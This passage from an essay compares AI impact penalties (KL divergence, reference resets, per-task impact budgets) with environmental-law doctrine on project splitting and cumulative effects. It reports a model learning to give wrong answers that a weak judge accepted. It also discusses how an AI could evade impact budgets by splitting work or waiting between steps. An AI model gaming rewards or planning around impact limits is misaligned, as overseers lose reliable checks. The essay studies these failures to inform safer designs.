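Resets helped a lot with most of the summaries, but with the instructions they made little difference or did some harm. Training without a penalty gave the worst results at every size where the researchers tested it.

One of the summary experiments also tested the β/k rule. Under this rule, a model with resets and a weight of 0.3 should, after five rounds, match a model with a fixed reference and a weight of 0.06. The two got similar scores from the reward model used in training, but the true judge rated the model with resets clearly higher, so resetting does more than weaken the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues think that the long rounds let the model settle where small changes in its parameters hardly affect the reward, and that the reward is more accurate there. This is an advantage of the gradual route, but there is still no limit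 on how far the model can go.

Whether a limit does more good than harm seems to depend on how reliable the reward is. In the same study, models were trained on school mathematics problems. When a simple program checked the answers, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1 percent accuracy without a penalty and 44.2 percent with a fixed reference. When a small language model judged the answers instead, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent. With a fixed reference, its true accuracy rose to 55.5 percent.

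A newer reference doesn't reliably prevent a collapse. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model until its score on a competition test peaked, made that version the reference and continued training. The score improved briefly and then fell at weights up to 0.1, while at a weight of 1 it stayed stable but stopped improving. With the original model as the reference, the score fell quickly, so the fixed reference was no safer in this case.

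Zhang and Ba tried a reference that moves gradually, as a running average of the model's past parameters. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, its average score was 34.8 percent with this reference, compared with 31.2 percent with a fixed one. They also found that some penalty was necessary to prevent a collapse.

Suppose the reward keeps pushing the model in one direction with constant force. Under their equations, a model with a fixed reference stops where the penalty balances the push. With a moving-average reference, the gap between model and reference settles at a constant size while both keep moving. If, at each step, the reference closes 1 percent of the gap and the penalty pulls the model back by another 1 percent of it, the model travels at half the speed it would have without a penalty, but there is no limit on how far it can go.

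*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends keeping the reference fixed and either raising the weight of the divergence penalty or stopping earlier. This is the opposite of NVIDIA's advice. The guide describes runs in which the training reward rises and the model keeps diverging from the frozen reference while scores on unseen problems fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. If the reference is meant to preserve the original model's abilities, each reset weakens that protection.

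Developers could use two reference models, penalising divergence from a recent version to keep training stable and measuring divergence from the original to decide when to stop. Ackermann and colleagues measured divergence from the original in one experiment, but only to compare methods. Taking this extra measurement requires keeping a copy of the original model and running it on some of the answers.

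### Distance from the original and forgetting

The best evidence that total distance matters comes from research on forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings, some to imitate supplied answers and others by reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They then tested older abilities, such as general knowledge and programming for the language models. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

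To find out why, they used a small network that had learned to recognise both digits and items of clothing. They then trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digit images, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 percent for the total size of the parameter changes. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 percent.

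Forgetting depended more on how far the model moved from the original than on the training method. When the researchers constructed labels that solved the odd-even task with the least possible divergence, a network trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning normally keeps a model close to the original because it makes some of the model's own answers more likely, whereas imitation can train it to give answers it would hardly ever have given.

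All these distances are measured from the original model, so a developer who looks only at the divergence since the last reset would miss most of the change. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), a model trained by imitation scored 7.39 percentage points below its original level on instruction following at the first checkpoint and 11.83 points below at the last. Measured from the first checkpoint, the loss would be only 4.44 points. Adding a KL penalty generally reduced such losses, but it also reduced the improvements from training.

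Later results weaken the evidence for a link between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 across its models and tasks, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions and navigation. Reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting, and a KL penalty slowed new learning without preventing the forgetting. The paper argues that the usual penalty measures divergence on the new task's inputs, while forgetting is a change in how the model responds to inputs from old tasks, so the penalty can track forgetting only if the tasks are similar enough. Shenfeld and colleagues themselves had no explanation for the link and didn't test it on the largest models.

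A fixed reference also protects only what the original model could do. In tests on mathematics and programming, *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found a fixed reference less effective at preserving successes the model achieved during training. Resetting the reference would include those successes in the baseline, along with any faults the model had acquired by then.

### From behaviour to the world

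KL divergence measures change in a model's behaviour, not in the world. The forest-clearing AI has a divergence of 0 from its original version as long as it behaves the same way at every step. A model that rewords all its answers may have a large divergence and almost no effect on anything.

Even a small divergence can matter if people use a model often enough. Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful action in a given decision from one in a million to one in a thousand. The KL divergence for that decision is about 0.006, far below the 0.37 in the yes-or-no example. Over a million such decisions, the expected number of harmful actions rises from 1 to 1,000.

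Some inferences about outcomes are still possible. Luo and colleagues prove that the average score on an earlier task can change by at most

B × √(H × D / 2),

where B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token. Here D compares the old model with the new one on the earlier task's inputs, along answers that the old model would write. If the score counts harmful answers, the formula limits how much more common they can become on those inputs. For scores between 0 and 1, answers of up to 1,000 tokens and a D of 0.00001, the change is at most about 0.07. At a D of 0.002 the limit is 1, which rules out nothing.

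The limit applies to the two models being compared. If a developer resets the reference ten times and knows only that D stayed at 0.00001 in each round, the score may have changed by 0.07 per round, or 0.7 in total.

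## A United States pipeline reviewed in four parts

A developer who resets a language model's reference decides where one round of change ends and the next begins, much as a company seeking environmental approval often decides where one project ends and the next begins. Between 2010 and 2013, the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company upgraded almost 200 miles of gas pipeline as four separate projects, and the federal agency in charge reviewed the third without considering the other three. In 2014, a court ruled against the agency because it had treated part of a project as the whole and, separately, because it had not added up the effects of other projects in the same area.

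The case arose under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before they build, fund or approve them. An agency's short assessment ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to prepare a full impact statement.

Even a complete review doesn't limit the harm a project may do, because an agency can approve the harm as long as it has studied it first. The Supreme Court called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in an opinion reproduced in part in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*.

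### Four upgrades to one line

The pipeline carries gas from western Pennsylvania to northern New Jersey. It dates from the 1950s, and until 2010 its eastern leg consisted almost entirely of 24-inch pipe. Tennessee Gas then carried out four projects that laid 30-inch pipe alongside and joined the two so that they worked as one system. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the projects in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014).

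| Project | New pipe | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Line Project | about 130 miles in eight sections | approved May 2010, finished November 2011 |
| Northeast Supply Diversification Project | 6.8 miles in one section | application November 2010 |
| Northeast Project | 40 miles in five sections | application March 2011, approved May 2012 |
| MPP Project | 7.9 miles in one section | application December 2011 |

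The first project left seven gaps where there was only old pipe, and the other three filled them. For most of the route, the company widened its cleared corridor by 25 feet, or about 3 acres per mile.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate gas pipelines, completed a short assessment of the Northeast Project in November 2011 and recommended a finding of no significant impact. The Delaware Riverkeeper Network and other environmental groups had objected a year earlier, before the company formally applied, that the project belonged to a larger development plan. By the groups' count, the Northeast Project cleared 265 acres of forest and all four projects permanently deforested 628 acres, so the Commission's assessment covered roughly two fifths of the lost forest.

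### Two separate failings

The same neighbouring upgrades mattered to both of the court's findings, which makes the findings easy to confuse.

| | Segmentation | Cumulative effects |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency must decide | which works make up the project | what else affects the same area |
| Whose actions count | only those that form one undertaking | anyone's |
| What the Commission did wrong | reviewed one of four connected upgrades as a complete project | dismissed the effects of the other three without analysis |
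| What would correct it | one review of all four | a review that adds the effects of the others |

An agency can make either mistake without the other. If the Commission had reviewed all four upgrades together but ignored nearby gas wells, it would have avoided segmentation but still left out cumulative effects. It would still have segmented the project if it had written four separate assessments, even if each one covered all the damage from the four upgrades.

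A joint review also leaves an agency more choices. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court reasoned that an agency can compare alternatives only if it considers related pending proposals together. An agency that reviews only the third stretch of a pipeline can hardly propose a different route for the whole pipeline.

On cumulative effects, the D.C. Circuit relied on the White House Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 regulations. The regulations defined a cumulative impact as the impact of an action added to that of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever undertakes them. It can build up over time from actions that are "individually minor but collectively significant". This is close to a definition of drift, except that the steps may come from different people.

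An earlier ruling had set out five steps for applying the definition. The agency must identify the area the project affects, the project's effects there, other actions that affect the same area, the effects of those actions, and the overall effect of all of them combined. The Commission did little beyond the first two steps. Its assessment discussed groundwater, soil, habitat and wildlife, but only for the Northeast Project. It predicted in a single sentence that the connected pipelines would not contribute significantly to cumulative impacts. It left out the second upgrade because that project was at least 25 miles away, although both projects were part of the same line.

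The court also noted that the first upgrade had recently disturbed the adjoining land and disrupted the flow of water through its wetlands. An assessment that treats this disturbed land as normal uses a moving baseline. Counting past actions corrects this in principle, but agencies may do it poorly in practice, as gas permits in north-east British Columbia show.

All three judges agreed about the cumulative effects, but Janice Rogers Brown declined to join the finding of segmentation. Because several of the upgrades were complete, she expected the only practical result to be a more thorough account of cumulative effects. Laurence Silberman joined both findings but thought cumulative effects were the stronger ground. The court sent the case back to the Commission for further study, but by then the whole upgrade was in service, Courthouse News reported.

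### The highway tests

Disputes about roads first led judges to work out when parts make up one project. In San Antonio, officials planned an expressway through a large park and sought federal money for the two ends while they studied the middle. A federal appeals court stopped construction in 1971 because the finished ends would have left little real choice about the section through the park. Two years later, in *Indian Lookout Alliance v. Volpe*, another court, reviewing an Iowa freeway, relied on federal guidance that called for highway sections to run between logical end points, such as towns or major crossroads.

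The Federal Highway Administration later put similar tests into its regulations. According to *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025), a highway section must have logical end points, be useful by itself, and not restrict the choice of alternatives. The Council's 1978 regulations gave all agencies a broader rule. Actions were connected if one triggered another, one could not proceed without another, or they were interdependent parts of a larger action that justified them.

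| Test | Sign that a part is a separate project | The pipeline upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Connected actions | it can proceed and makes sense without the others | all the gas passes through every section |
| Logical end points | it starts and stops at places that matter to its users | gas can't enter or leave between sections |
| Independent usefulness | it would be worth building alone | the upgrades shared costs and made each other cheaper |
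| Overlap in time | years pass between the parts | the Commission was reviewing the third while the others were under construction or review |
| Commitment to later parts | it leaves later choices open | the court did not rely on this test |

The Commission argued that its end points were acceptable because no others were more logical. The court replied that this reasoning would have allowed the Commission to approve the pipeline in one-foot sections.

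The Commission's other main argument was that each upgrade was independent because it had its own customers, who had signed contracts for the extra capacity. But the Commission required companies to show that new customers would pay for a project, so Tennessee Gas would have needed such contracts however it divided the work. The contracts were therefore not evidence that any part was independent.

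The company also linked the projects in its own pricing, asking to combine the costs of the first and third upgrades because the first made the third so cheap. The first added 350,000 dekatherms of daily capacity (a dekatherm is about 1,000 cubic feet of gas) with 130 miles of pipe, or about 2,700 dekatherms per mile. The third added 636,000 dekatherms with 40 miles of pipe, or 15,900 per mile. New compressors account for part of the difference, but it still shows why small steps can be hard to stop. If each step makes the next more profitable, a constant penalty per step deters less as the total grows.

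Tennessee Gas said it had not planned all four upgrades when it started the first. The court accepted that this might be true but did not think it mattered, because the upgrades were clearly connected by the time the Commission reviewed the third. The tests therefore don't require proof that a developer divided the work on purpose.

The ruling depended heavily on timing. The court said that if the first upgrade had entered service ten years earlier, the gap would have supported separate review. JD Supra, a legal news service, reports that a later ruling called the overlap in timing the "critical" factor in the pipeline case. A developer who can wait therefore has a good chance of having the next project reviewed separately, even if the forest lost to the first has not grown back.

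### A road that passed

The same appeals court had ruled for the government in 1987, in *Coalition on Sensible Transportation v. Dole*. Officials wanted to widen about 16 miles of Interstate 270 in Maryland and alter five interchanges. The stretch began at a spur road, and the challengers thought the review should have covered more of the network.

The court found it hard to say where a road within a city region logically ends. The Beltway, the ring road around Washington, was no better an end point than the spur, because 45 percent of the traffic on the interstate neither began nor ended its journey there. The wider road was useful by itself, since drivers could join and leave it at towns along the way. It would also ease traffic on neighbouring roads, but the court reasoned that if such benefits were enough to combine projects, no road could count as independent, because every road in a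 network has them.

The argument about equally logical end points therefore succeeded for the road but failed for the pipeline. The road had exits, while gas that entered one end of the eastern leg had to pass through every new section to reach the other. It helps to ask who would benefit if work stopped after a given part. Thousands of drivers would benefit from one finished part of the interstate. A partial pipeline upgrade would still add some capacity, but the court found that its value depended on the other parts.

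The commitment test was easier to apply in *Taxpayers Watchdog v. Stanley* (1987), about a subway in Los Angeles. Officials had given up a longer line and proposed a shorter one. The court allowed them to review the shorter line on its own because it had logical end points and substantial independent use, left alternatives open, and did not irretrievably commit federal money to related projects. In San Antonio, by contrast, the two finished ends would have put strong pressure on officials to build the middle.

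### The case against wide review

The interstate ruling already contains one objection, which is that an agency required to review every connected project would never finish. For example, a pipeline serves wells, the wells need roads, and the gas goes to power stations.

Critics also point to cost and delay. Dobkin (2025) argues that lawsuits have widened reviews over the years, prolonging them and making compliance more expensive. The House Natural Resources Committee (2024), in a memo arguing for reform, puts the average lawsuit over an impact statement at 4.2 years. However, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter to House leaders from environmental law scholars, reports that impact statements took a median of 2.2 years to complete in 2024, 28 percent faster than in 2020. Kranz and Perls cite research finding that serious delays under NEPA are rare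 and often come from understaffed agencies and overlapping standards.

These figures are compatible because one covers the statements that end up in court and the other covers how long agencies take to write statements. Neither isolates the burden of counting cumulative effects, so they don't show whether that part of a review is worthwhile.

The objection that a review would require speculation is stronger against a duty to predict later projects than against a duty to count earlier ones. When the Commission approved the first upgrade in May 2010, the company had not applied for the other three, so predicting them might have required guesswork. The Supreme Court had also ruled in 1981 that agencies need not review projects that nobody has proposed. By the third review, however, the Commission had approved the first upgrade and had the company's second application on file, so it could count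 both using only its existing records.

Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains that the Supreme Court held in 2004 that an agency need not analyse effects it has no authority to prevent. This rule makes sense if the analysis is only meant to inform a decision about those effects. It is less convincing if the agency has to decide how much more damage an area can bear, because that depends on all the damage there, including damage the agency could not have stopped. The rule hardly matters in the pipeline case, since the Commission had authority over all four upgrades.

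### The law since 2023

These objections have largely prevailed. In 2023 Congress amended NEPA to require analysis only of environmental effects that are "reasonably foreseeable", a change the Bipartisan Policy Center (2023) describes as narrowing. Congress also reduced the time and length allowed for many reviews.

In February 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all its NEPA regulations, after President Trump revoked the order that had authorised them. The regulations had required agencies to consider cumulative effects from 1978 to 2020 and again from 2022. Agencies now had to rely on the statute and their own rules. According to Kranz and Perls, the Council's new guidance directs agencies to avoid the concept of cumulative effects when they revise those rules, because the statute doesn't use the term and covers reasonably foreseeable effects whatever their label. The Interior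 and Energy departments, among others, issued new procedures broadly along these lines in mid-2025. An agency may still consider combined effects, but no government-wide rule requires it to.

The Supreme Court went further in May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal railway regulator had written a review of more than 3,600 pages, but the D.C. Circuit rejected it because it did not adequately cover the extra drilling in Utah or refining on the Gulf Coast. More than three years after the regulator approved the railway, construction had not begun. The Supreme Court reversed the D.C. Circuit's decision 8–0. It held that an agency need not study the effects of projects "separate in time or place" from the one it is reviewing, and that courts must give agencies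 substantial deference in deciding which effects to study.

This ruling affects the two failings in the pipeline case differently. Cumulative effects come from other projects by definition, so Kranz and Perls doubt that courts will still require agencies to count them where no regulation does. Segmentation remains unlawful in principle, since an agency must still study the whole project before it. But whether two projects are separate is now largely a factual question, and courts defer to the agency on it. Kranz and Perls warn that this could blur the line between separate projects and unlawful segmentation.

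The case against reviewing the four upgrades separately would still be strong. They shared an owner, a regulator, a route and a period of construction, and the Commission's explanation was poor. But the regulations on connected actions that the court applied in 2014 are gone, and the Commission might now win with a better explanation.

Appeals judges quickly adopted the new approach. Eight days after the ruling, Judge Karen Henderson of the D.C. Circuit wrote separately in a case against the Commission and criticised the courts for dramatically expanding NEPA. Later in 2025, in *Sierra Club v. FERC*, the D.C. Circuit let the Commission review about 1,000 feet of pipe at the Mexican border separately from the Texas pipeline, more than 150 miles long, that would supply it. The case differs from the four upgrades because the Commission does not regulate the longer line, but the part under review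 was a tiny fraction of the whole.

Congress then changed the statute again. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33 on November 19, 2026 (Johansson, 2026, *Senate Permitting Bill*), and the House followed by 249 to 176 (Williams, 2026, *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats*). The president signed it on December 3 (White House, 2026, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*).

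Three provisions of the bill affect how agencies review harm that builds up through small steps. *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review* (Waters, 2026) describes one of them. The version introduced in September directs agencies to leave out of impact statements any effects that relate to separate existing or future projects. *Seven County* allowed agencies to ignore such effects, but the bill would require them to, so they could no longer choose to count the effects of separate projects together.

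The bill also narrows the range of federal decisions that need review and adds exclusions. Johansson's *BAAJA and NEPA* (2026) lists examples that include certain gas pipeline activities and some infrastructure repairs that cost less than 10 million dollars. A cost limit like this exempts small steps, and European courts have dealt with similar problems when governments exempted projects below a set size. R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026), which supports the change, describes an exclusion for upgrades to existing gas pipelines. The Northeast Project was such an upgrade, but whether it would qualify depends on the exclusion's conditions.

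Finally, challengers get 150 days to sue instead of six years, according to Bookbinder (2026) in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a critical memo on the October text. Bookbinder concedes that this is usually long enough for people who took part in the review. The deadline is a greater obstacle when a pattern becomes visible only with the third or fourth project. The Senate amended the bill before passing it, so the details of the final law may differ from these descriptions.

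The law has advantages that this list leaves out. Gerrard (2026), in *Senate Bipartisan Permit Reform Bill Would Upend Many Environmental Laws*, calls the bill very good for developers of many clean and fossil energy projects, especially power lines. A country that wants to replace its power stations quickly has reason to want faster permits.

The combined effect is that a project's boundary matters much more. Under the 1978 regulations, an agency that wrongly treated a connected upgrade as separate should still have included the upgrade's damage in its review, because it had a duty to count cumulative effects. Without that duty, a neighbouring upgrade counts in full if it belongs to the same project and may not count at all if it doesn't.

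### Which steps belong to one undertaking

An AI with an impact budget for each task raises the same problem. Suppose the AI in the forest example may clear up to 40 hectares per task. It clears 30 hectares for a road and then 30 for a farm at the end of it. If the road and the farm count as separate tasks, each stays within the budget, but if they count as one task, the total exceeds it by 20 hectares.

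If the road leads only to the farm, it has no logical end point and no use without the farm, and building it commits the AI to clearing the second area. The tests then point to a single undertaking. If the road also connects two towns and the farm follows ten years later, the tests point to two separate undertakings, although the forest loses 60 hectares in both cases.

An AI that knew these tests could plan around them, for instance by giving each part a minor use of its own or by waiting between parts. Turner's epochs replace the tests with a date on which the running total returns to zero, which is simpler but also gives the AI a reason to wait. A single budget for everything the AI ever does would need no tests, but unrelated tasks would draw on the same allowance, and a road built this year could leave too little of it for a hospital ten years later.

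The tests also would not connect a hundred AIs that each clear one hectare for their own reasons, because their steps have no common purpose and each is useful without the rest. The 1978 definition depended on the area affected, not on who was acting or why, so it would have included them all. A designer who limits impact per undertaking therefore has to decide in advance which steps belong together, and has to keep the AI from changing that grouping later.

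## Irish size thresholds and the European Court of Justice

The American duty to count other people's projects applied only when an agency was already reviewing a project, and many small projects are never reviewed. European governments may exempt projects below a set size from environmental assessment, and in 1999 the European Union's highest court ruled that Ireland had done so unlawfully.

A European directive of 1985 requires an assessment before a project goes ahead if its nature, size or location makes significant environmental effects likely. Long-distance railways and some other kinds of project always need one. For projects on a second list, which includes peat extraction and new forests, each government decides which ones need an assessment and may use size thresholds to do so. As in the United States, a government may still approve a harmful project after studying it, according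 to a ruling in the European Commission's *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022), a digest of the court's decisions.

### What happened below the thresholds

The European Commission, which enforces EU law, challenged four Irish thresholds. The European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999) sets out the Commission's evidence.

| Land use | Threshold | The Commission's evidence |
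|---|---|---|
| Peat extraction | 50 hectares | at least 49 companies at work, and not one assessment |
| New forest | 70 hectares (200 until 1996) | planting on a bog of great scientific interest, some of it with public grants |
| Land reclamation | 100 hectares | 59 new sites in one limestone landscape, 256 hectares in all |
| Intensive farming of uncultivated land | 100 hectares | 60,000 hectares under intensive sheep farming, with serious damage |

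The limestone landscape is the Burren in County Clare, known for its plants and archaeological remains. Bulldozers had levelled the rock to make pasture, destroying ancient field systems and holy wells. More than half of the 59 sites lay in areas that the authorities had proposed for protection. The average site covered just over 4 hectares, so even a threshold of 5 hectares would have exempted a site of that size.

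At Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary, peat extraction began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares, so nobody had to assess it. When someone raised the question of an assessment in 1996, the works already covered more than 50 hectares. That same year, the Commission approved a grant of 344,000 ecus (the forerunner of the euro) to preserve this bog and its neighbour.

The forestry rule did contain a kind of running total, which included any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. But it didn't count other people's planting, so in theory 30 developers with 70 hectares each could have planted the whole of Pettigo Plateau, a bog of about 2,097 hectares, without an assessment. A single developer could also wait three years and start again from zero, as an AI could with Turner's epochs.

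### Ireland's defence

Ireland argued that the directive allowed thresholds and that the Commission had not shown that any developer had abused them. It also said that governments did not have to consider combined effects until a 1997 amendment. It considered the evidence weak because the Commission had named only one bog and the reclaimed land in the Burren made up less than 1 percent of the area. It added that other laws already protected valuable bogs.

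Ireland's best argument was that rural families had traditionally cut turf for their own use, and an assessment could cost more than a small plot was worth. The 50-hectare threshold was meant to separate this turf-cutting from commercial extraction. The cost is a good reason to exempt small plots, but it hardly explains why the threshold had to be 50 hectares. Ireland's own threshold for quarrying stone, gravel, sand or clay was 5 hectares, and local authorities could require an assessment below it.

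The court held that the Commission didn't have to prove abuse or wait for damage, because the fault lay in the wording of the Irish law. The directive was meant to prevent harm, so it would make little sense to require harm before a bad exemption could be challenged. The court could therefore judge the threshold itself and all the projects that might fall below it.

### Location and the sum

The first of the court's two reasons was that a threshold based only on size does not account for location. Even a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. For example, planting trees on a living blanket bog involves ploughing and draining it, which permanently destroys the bog. Ireland could have set several thresholds, with lower ones for sensitive places or more harmful kinds of work.

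The court has since applied this reasoning to cities. Austria required assessments only for urban projects of more than 15 hectares with more than 150,000 square metres of floor space. A developer planned a hotel, swimming pool and ice rink on 1.55 hectares in a historic centre. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice rules on criteria that determine requirement to assess* reports that the court found the Austrian rule incompatible with the directive because it took no account of location.

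The second reason was that a threshold may exempt a whole class of projects from assessment. A government exceeds its discretion if its threshold exempts practically all projects of one type, unless those projects "viewed as a whole" are unlikely to have significant effects. If each of the 49 peat companies worked one site just under the limit, almost 2,450 hectares would go without assessment. The test is whether the sites' combined effects would be significant, even if each site's effects might be minor.

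The ruling therefore allows small-step exemptions as long as governments consider the total impact when setting them. Since 2014 the directive has expressly allowed governments to set sizes below which projects need neither an assessment nor a preliminary check. The designer of an impact penalty could apply the same test before switching an AI on, by multiplying the largest exempt step by the number of steps the AI might take. If that number has no limit, as in the earlier example of steps under 2, the exemption fails the test however small the exempt step is.

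The ruling did not apply to sheep farming. The court accepted that sheep farming had grown without restraint, encouraged by subsidies, and might be harming the land. But the Commission had not shown that sheep farming as practised in Ireland was a "project" under the directive. Ireland had called it absurd to make farmers ask for consent whenever they wanted to graze more sheep. The growth in sheep farming was the most gradual change in the case and, at 60,000 hectares, by far the largest, but under the law only projects could be added together.

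### A railway and a ring road

Governments can also stay under a threshold by splitting up their own plans. In *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of Spain* (2004), the European Court of Justice considered a 13.2-kilometre stretch of railway between Las Palmas and Oropesa on Spain's east coast. Spain was adding a second track and moving more than half of the stretch to a new route around the town of Benicasim. Long-distance lines always need an assessment, but Spain argued that this stretch only connected two neighbouring towns.

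The stretch belonged to a 251-kilometre line from Valencia to Tarragona, which was part of a planned corridor to the French border. Spain's argument would have allowed a government to divide such a line into about 19 stretches of this length without assessing any of them. The court rejected the argument and added that it made no difference whether the authorities had acted in good faith. It used the length of the whole line to decide whether the stretch needed assessment, but it did not require one study of the entire line, because the case concerned only the 13.2 kilometres.

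Madrid's city council divided the reconstruction of its ring road into 15 sub-projects. Regional rules required an assessment for road works longer than 5 kilometres, and only one of the 15 exceeded that length. The whole scheme was far longer, and some estimates suggested it would increase traffic by nearly 25 percent. The city said it wanted to reduce congestion and accidents, and that the works would be good for the environment.

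In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that expected benefits do not affect whether a project needs an assessment. It repeated the Irish ruling on combined effects and told the Madrid judge to consider whether the parts of the project should be assessed together because of their proximity, similarities and interactions. In 2009 it applied the same principle to a power line that crossed Austria's border. The line's total length exceeded Austria's threshold, although the Austrian section alone did not.

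In both Spanish cases, unlike in the Burren, public authorities had drawn up a single plan, named it and published its full length. This made splitting fairly easy to see, because a judge only had to compare the part with the whole.

### Linked projects that remain separate

English judges have had to decide how far this principle applies to connected projects with different purposes. Estates Gazette's *R (on the application of Larkfleet Ltd) v South Kesteven District Council* describes a 2015 Court of Appeal ruling about a link road south of Grantham. The road would complete a bypass and give access to a site for up to 4,000 homes. The housing developer was expected to pay part of the cost, and the design included a roundabout with a stub of road pointing towards the site.

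A rival developer's challenge failed because, although the homes needed the road, Grantham needed the road to relieve its traffic whether or not anyone built the homes. The court held that two projects do not become one just because their effects combine. It warned planning authorities to look out for developers who split up a single project to get an initial approval. But planning would slow down badly if authorities had to study every related scheme completely before approving any of them.

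The court allowed projects to be treated separately on the condition that someone assesses their combined effects. The first project's study must cover those effects as far as reasonably possible, and the second project then gets its own study. At Grantham, a masterplan already showed roughly where the green areas would be, though not the individual buildings, and the road's study used that information. Where this condition is met, the boundary between projects matters much less than it now does in the United States.

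The Court of Appeal did find project splitting in *Burridge v Breckland* (2013). According to Estates Gazette's *Environmental impact assessment and artificial project splitting*, a plant that made gas from organic material was to supply a heat and power plant about a kilometre away through an underground pipe. The court held that the council should have treated the two plants as one project.

By contrast, the High Court allowed two neighbouring housing developments near Canterbury, of 370 and 250 homes, to be treated as separate projects. Their developers had applied within a month of each other, and opponents argued that the effects overlapped. Landmark Chambers' *Dismissal of salami slicing style judicial review challenge to planning permission* reports that the court found no general duty to treat such neighbours as a single project, though their combined effects still had to be considered.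 Each development could go ahead without the other, whereas the power plant at Breckland depended on the gas.

### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

The recent cases mostly concern wind farms and the cables that connect them to the grid. In *Raeshaw Farms Limited against Scottish Ministers and another* (2026), the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, cancelled permission for eight turbines because the official who granted it had not properly considered whether the turbines and their grid cable were one project. The official had written that salami slicing means an attempt to get round the rules, and that nobody had attempted this. The court held that the test is the likely effect on the environment and that intention is irrelevant.

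The court also found merit in the objection that the official had counted the benefits of the electricity, which depended on the cable, but not any harm the cable might do. It took this point from an English case about a railway bridge that had no roads leading to it. The bridge's only purpose was to open up land for a new town of up to 10,195 homes, according to Lewis and Weekes, and the council had considered the benefits of those homes but not their environmental harm. A rule against counting only the benefits of the larger scheme is useful because it doesn't require anyone to decide where the project ends.

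Scottish judges still left the final decision to the planning authorities. Irish judges have gone further since 2014, treating a wind farm and its grid connection as one project on principle, and did so again in 2025. That year, the High Court of Galicia in Spain reached a similar result for a single wind farm. The Irish approach is more predictable. The Scottish approach leaves room for unusual cases, but it also lets an authority treat the wind farm and its connection as two projects if its reasoning is sound.

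Exemptions for small projects remain contested in Ireland. Projects below the thresholds may now go through a short "preliminary examination", but ORS's *EIA Screening in Ireland* reports that a 2026 High Court ruling raised doubts about whether this is legally enough. Solar farms remain outside the system. Arthur Cox's *Environment and Planning* reports that the High Court confirmed this in 2026 in a case from County Tipperary, where residents had based their argument on the private roads inside the solar farm. Like sheep farming, solar farms can spread without reaching a threshold that applies to them.

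### One application at a time

A planning authority has to decide on one application at a time, and a court usually sees a pattern after it has formed. Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* noted that the road in the Madrid case was almost complete by the time of the ruling. The victory was therefore of little use there.

An authority that tries to look ahead may find nothing definite to assess. In March 2026 an English judge upheld permission for a 950-metre slip road in Canterbury that would take spaces from a park-and-ride car park. Solicitors Journal's *Swire v Canterbury City Council* explains that the car park would probably need to expand, perhaps upwards or onto water meadows, but nobody had drawn up a scheme. The judge held that the council did not have to assess something so uncertain. In the case of the bridge without roads, however,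 Local Government Lawyer points out that uncertainty about the new town's size was no excuse for ignoring it. The outcomes probably differed because the bridge's only purpose was to serve the new town, while the slip road would be useful whether or not the car park expanded.

Developers can also have good commercial reasons for leaving later steps vague. In the Scottish case, a planner who had worked on 28 wind farm projects testified that none had assessed the grid connection in detail at the start. Grid connection agreements can cost tens of millions of pounds, so developers often wait until they have permission for the turbines. The opponents' consultant replied that this wind farm's connection point was already known and that the work could have begun earlier. The court found some support for that view.

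Considering earlier projects is easier than predicting later ones. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that an authority deciding whether a project needs an assessment must consider its effects together with those of other projects, including projects of a different kind. Under that rule, the first 4-hectare site in the Burren might still have gone ahead without an assessment, because there were few other effects to add to its own. At some later site the total would have become significant, and that applicant would have had to pay for a study that no earlier applicant needed. The authority would also have needed a record of the earlier sites. The figure of 59 came from a survey that Ireland's Heritage Council commissioned after it noticed the damage.

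## Permits approved one at a time in north-east British Columbia

Unlike Ireland, which had no count of the reclaimed sites in the Burren until somebody commissioned a survey, British Columbia had records of almost every well, road and logged area in its north-east. But no official had both the task of adding them up and the power to stop approvals at a limit. The Blueberry River First Nations, an Indigenous community near Fort St. John, sued the province over the combined effect of thousands of permits and won in the Supreme Court of British Columbia (*Yahey v. British Columbia*, 2021). Earlier treaty cases had each challenged a single permit or law.

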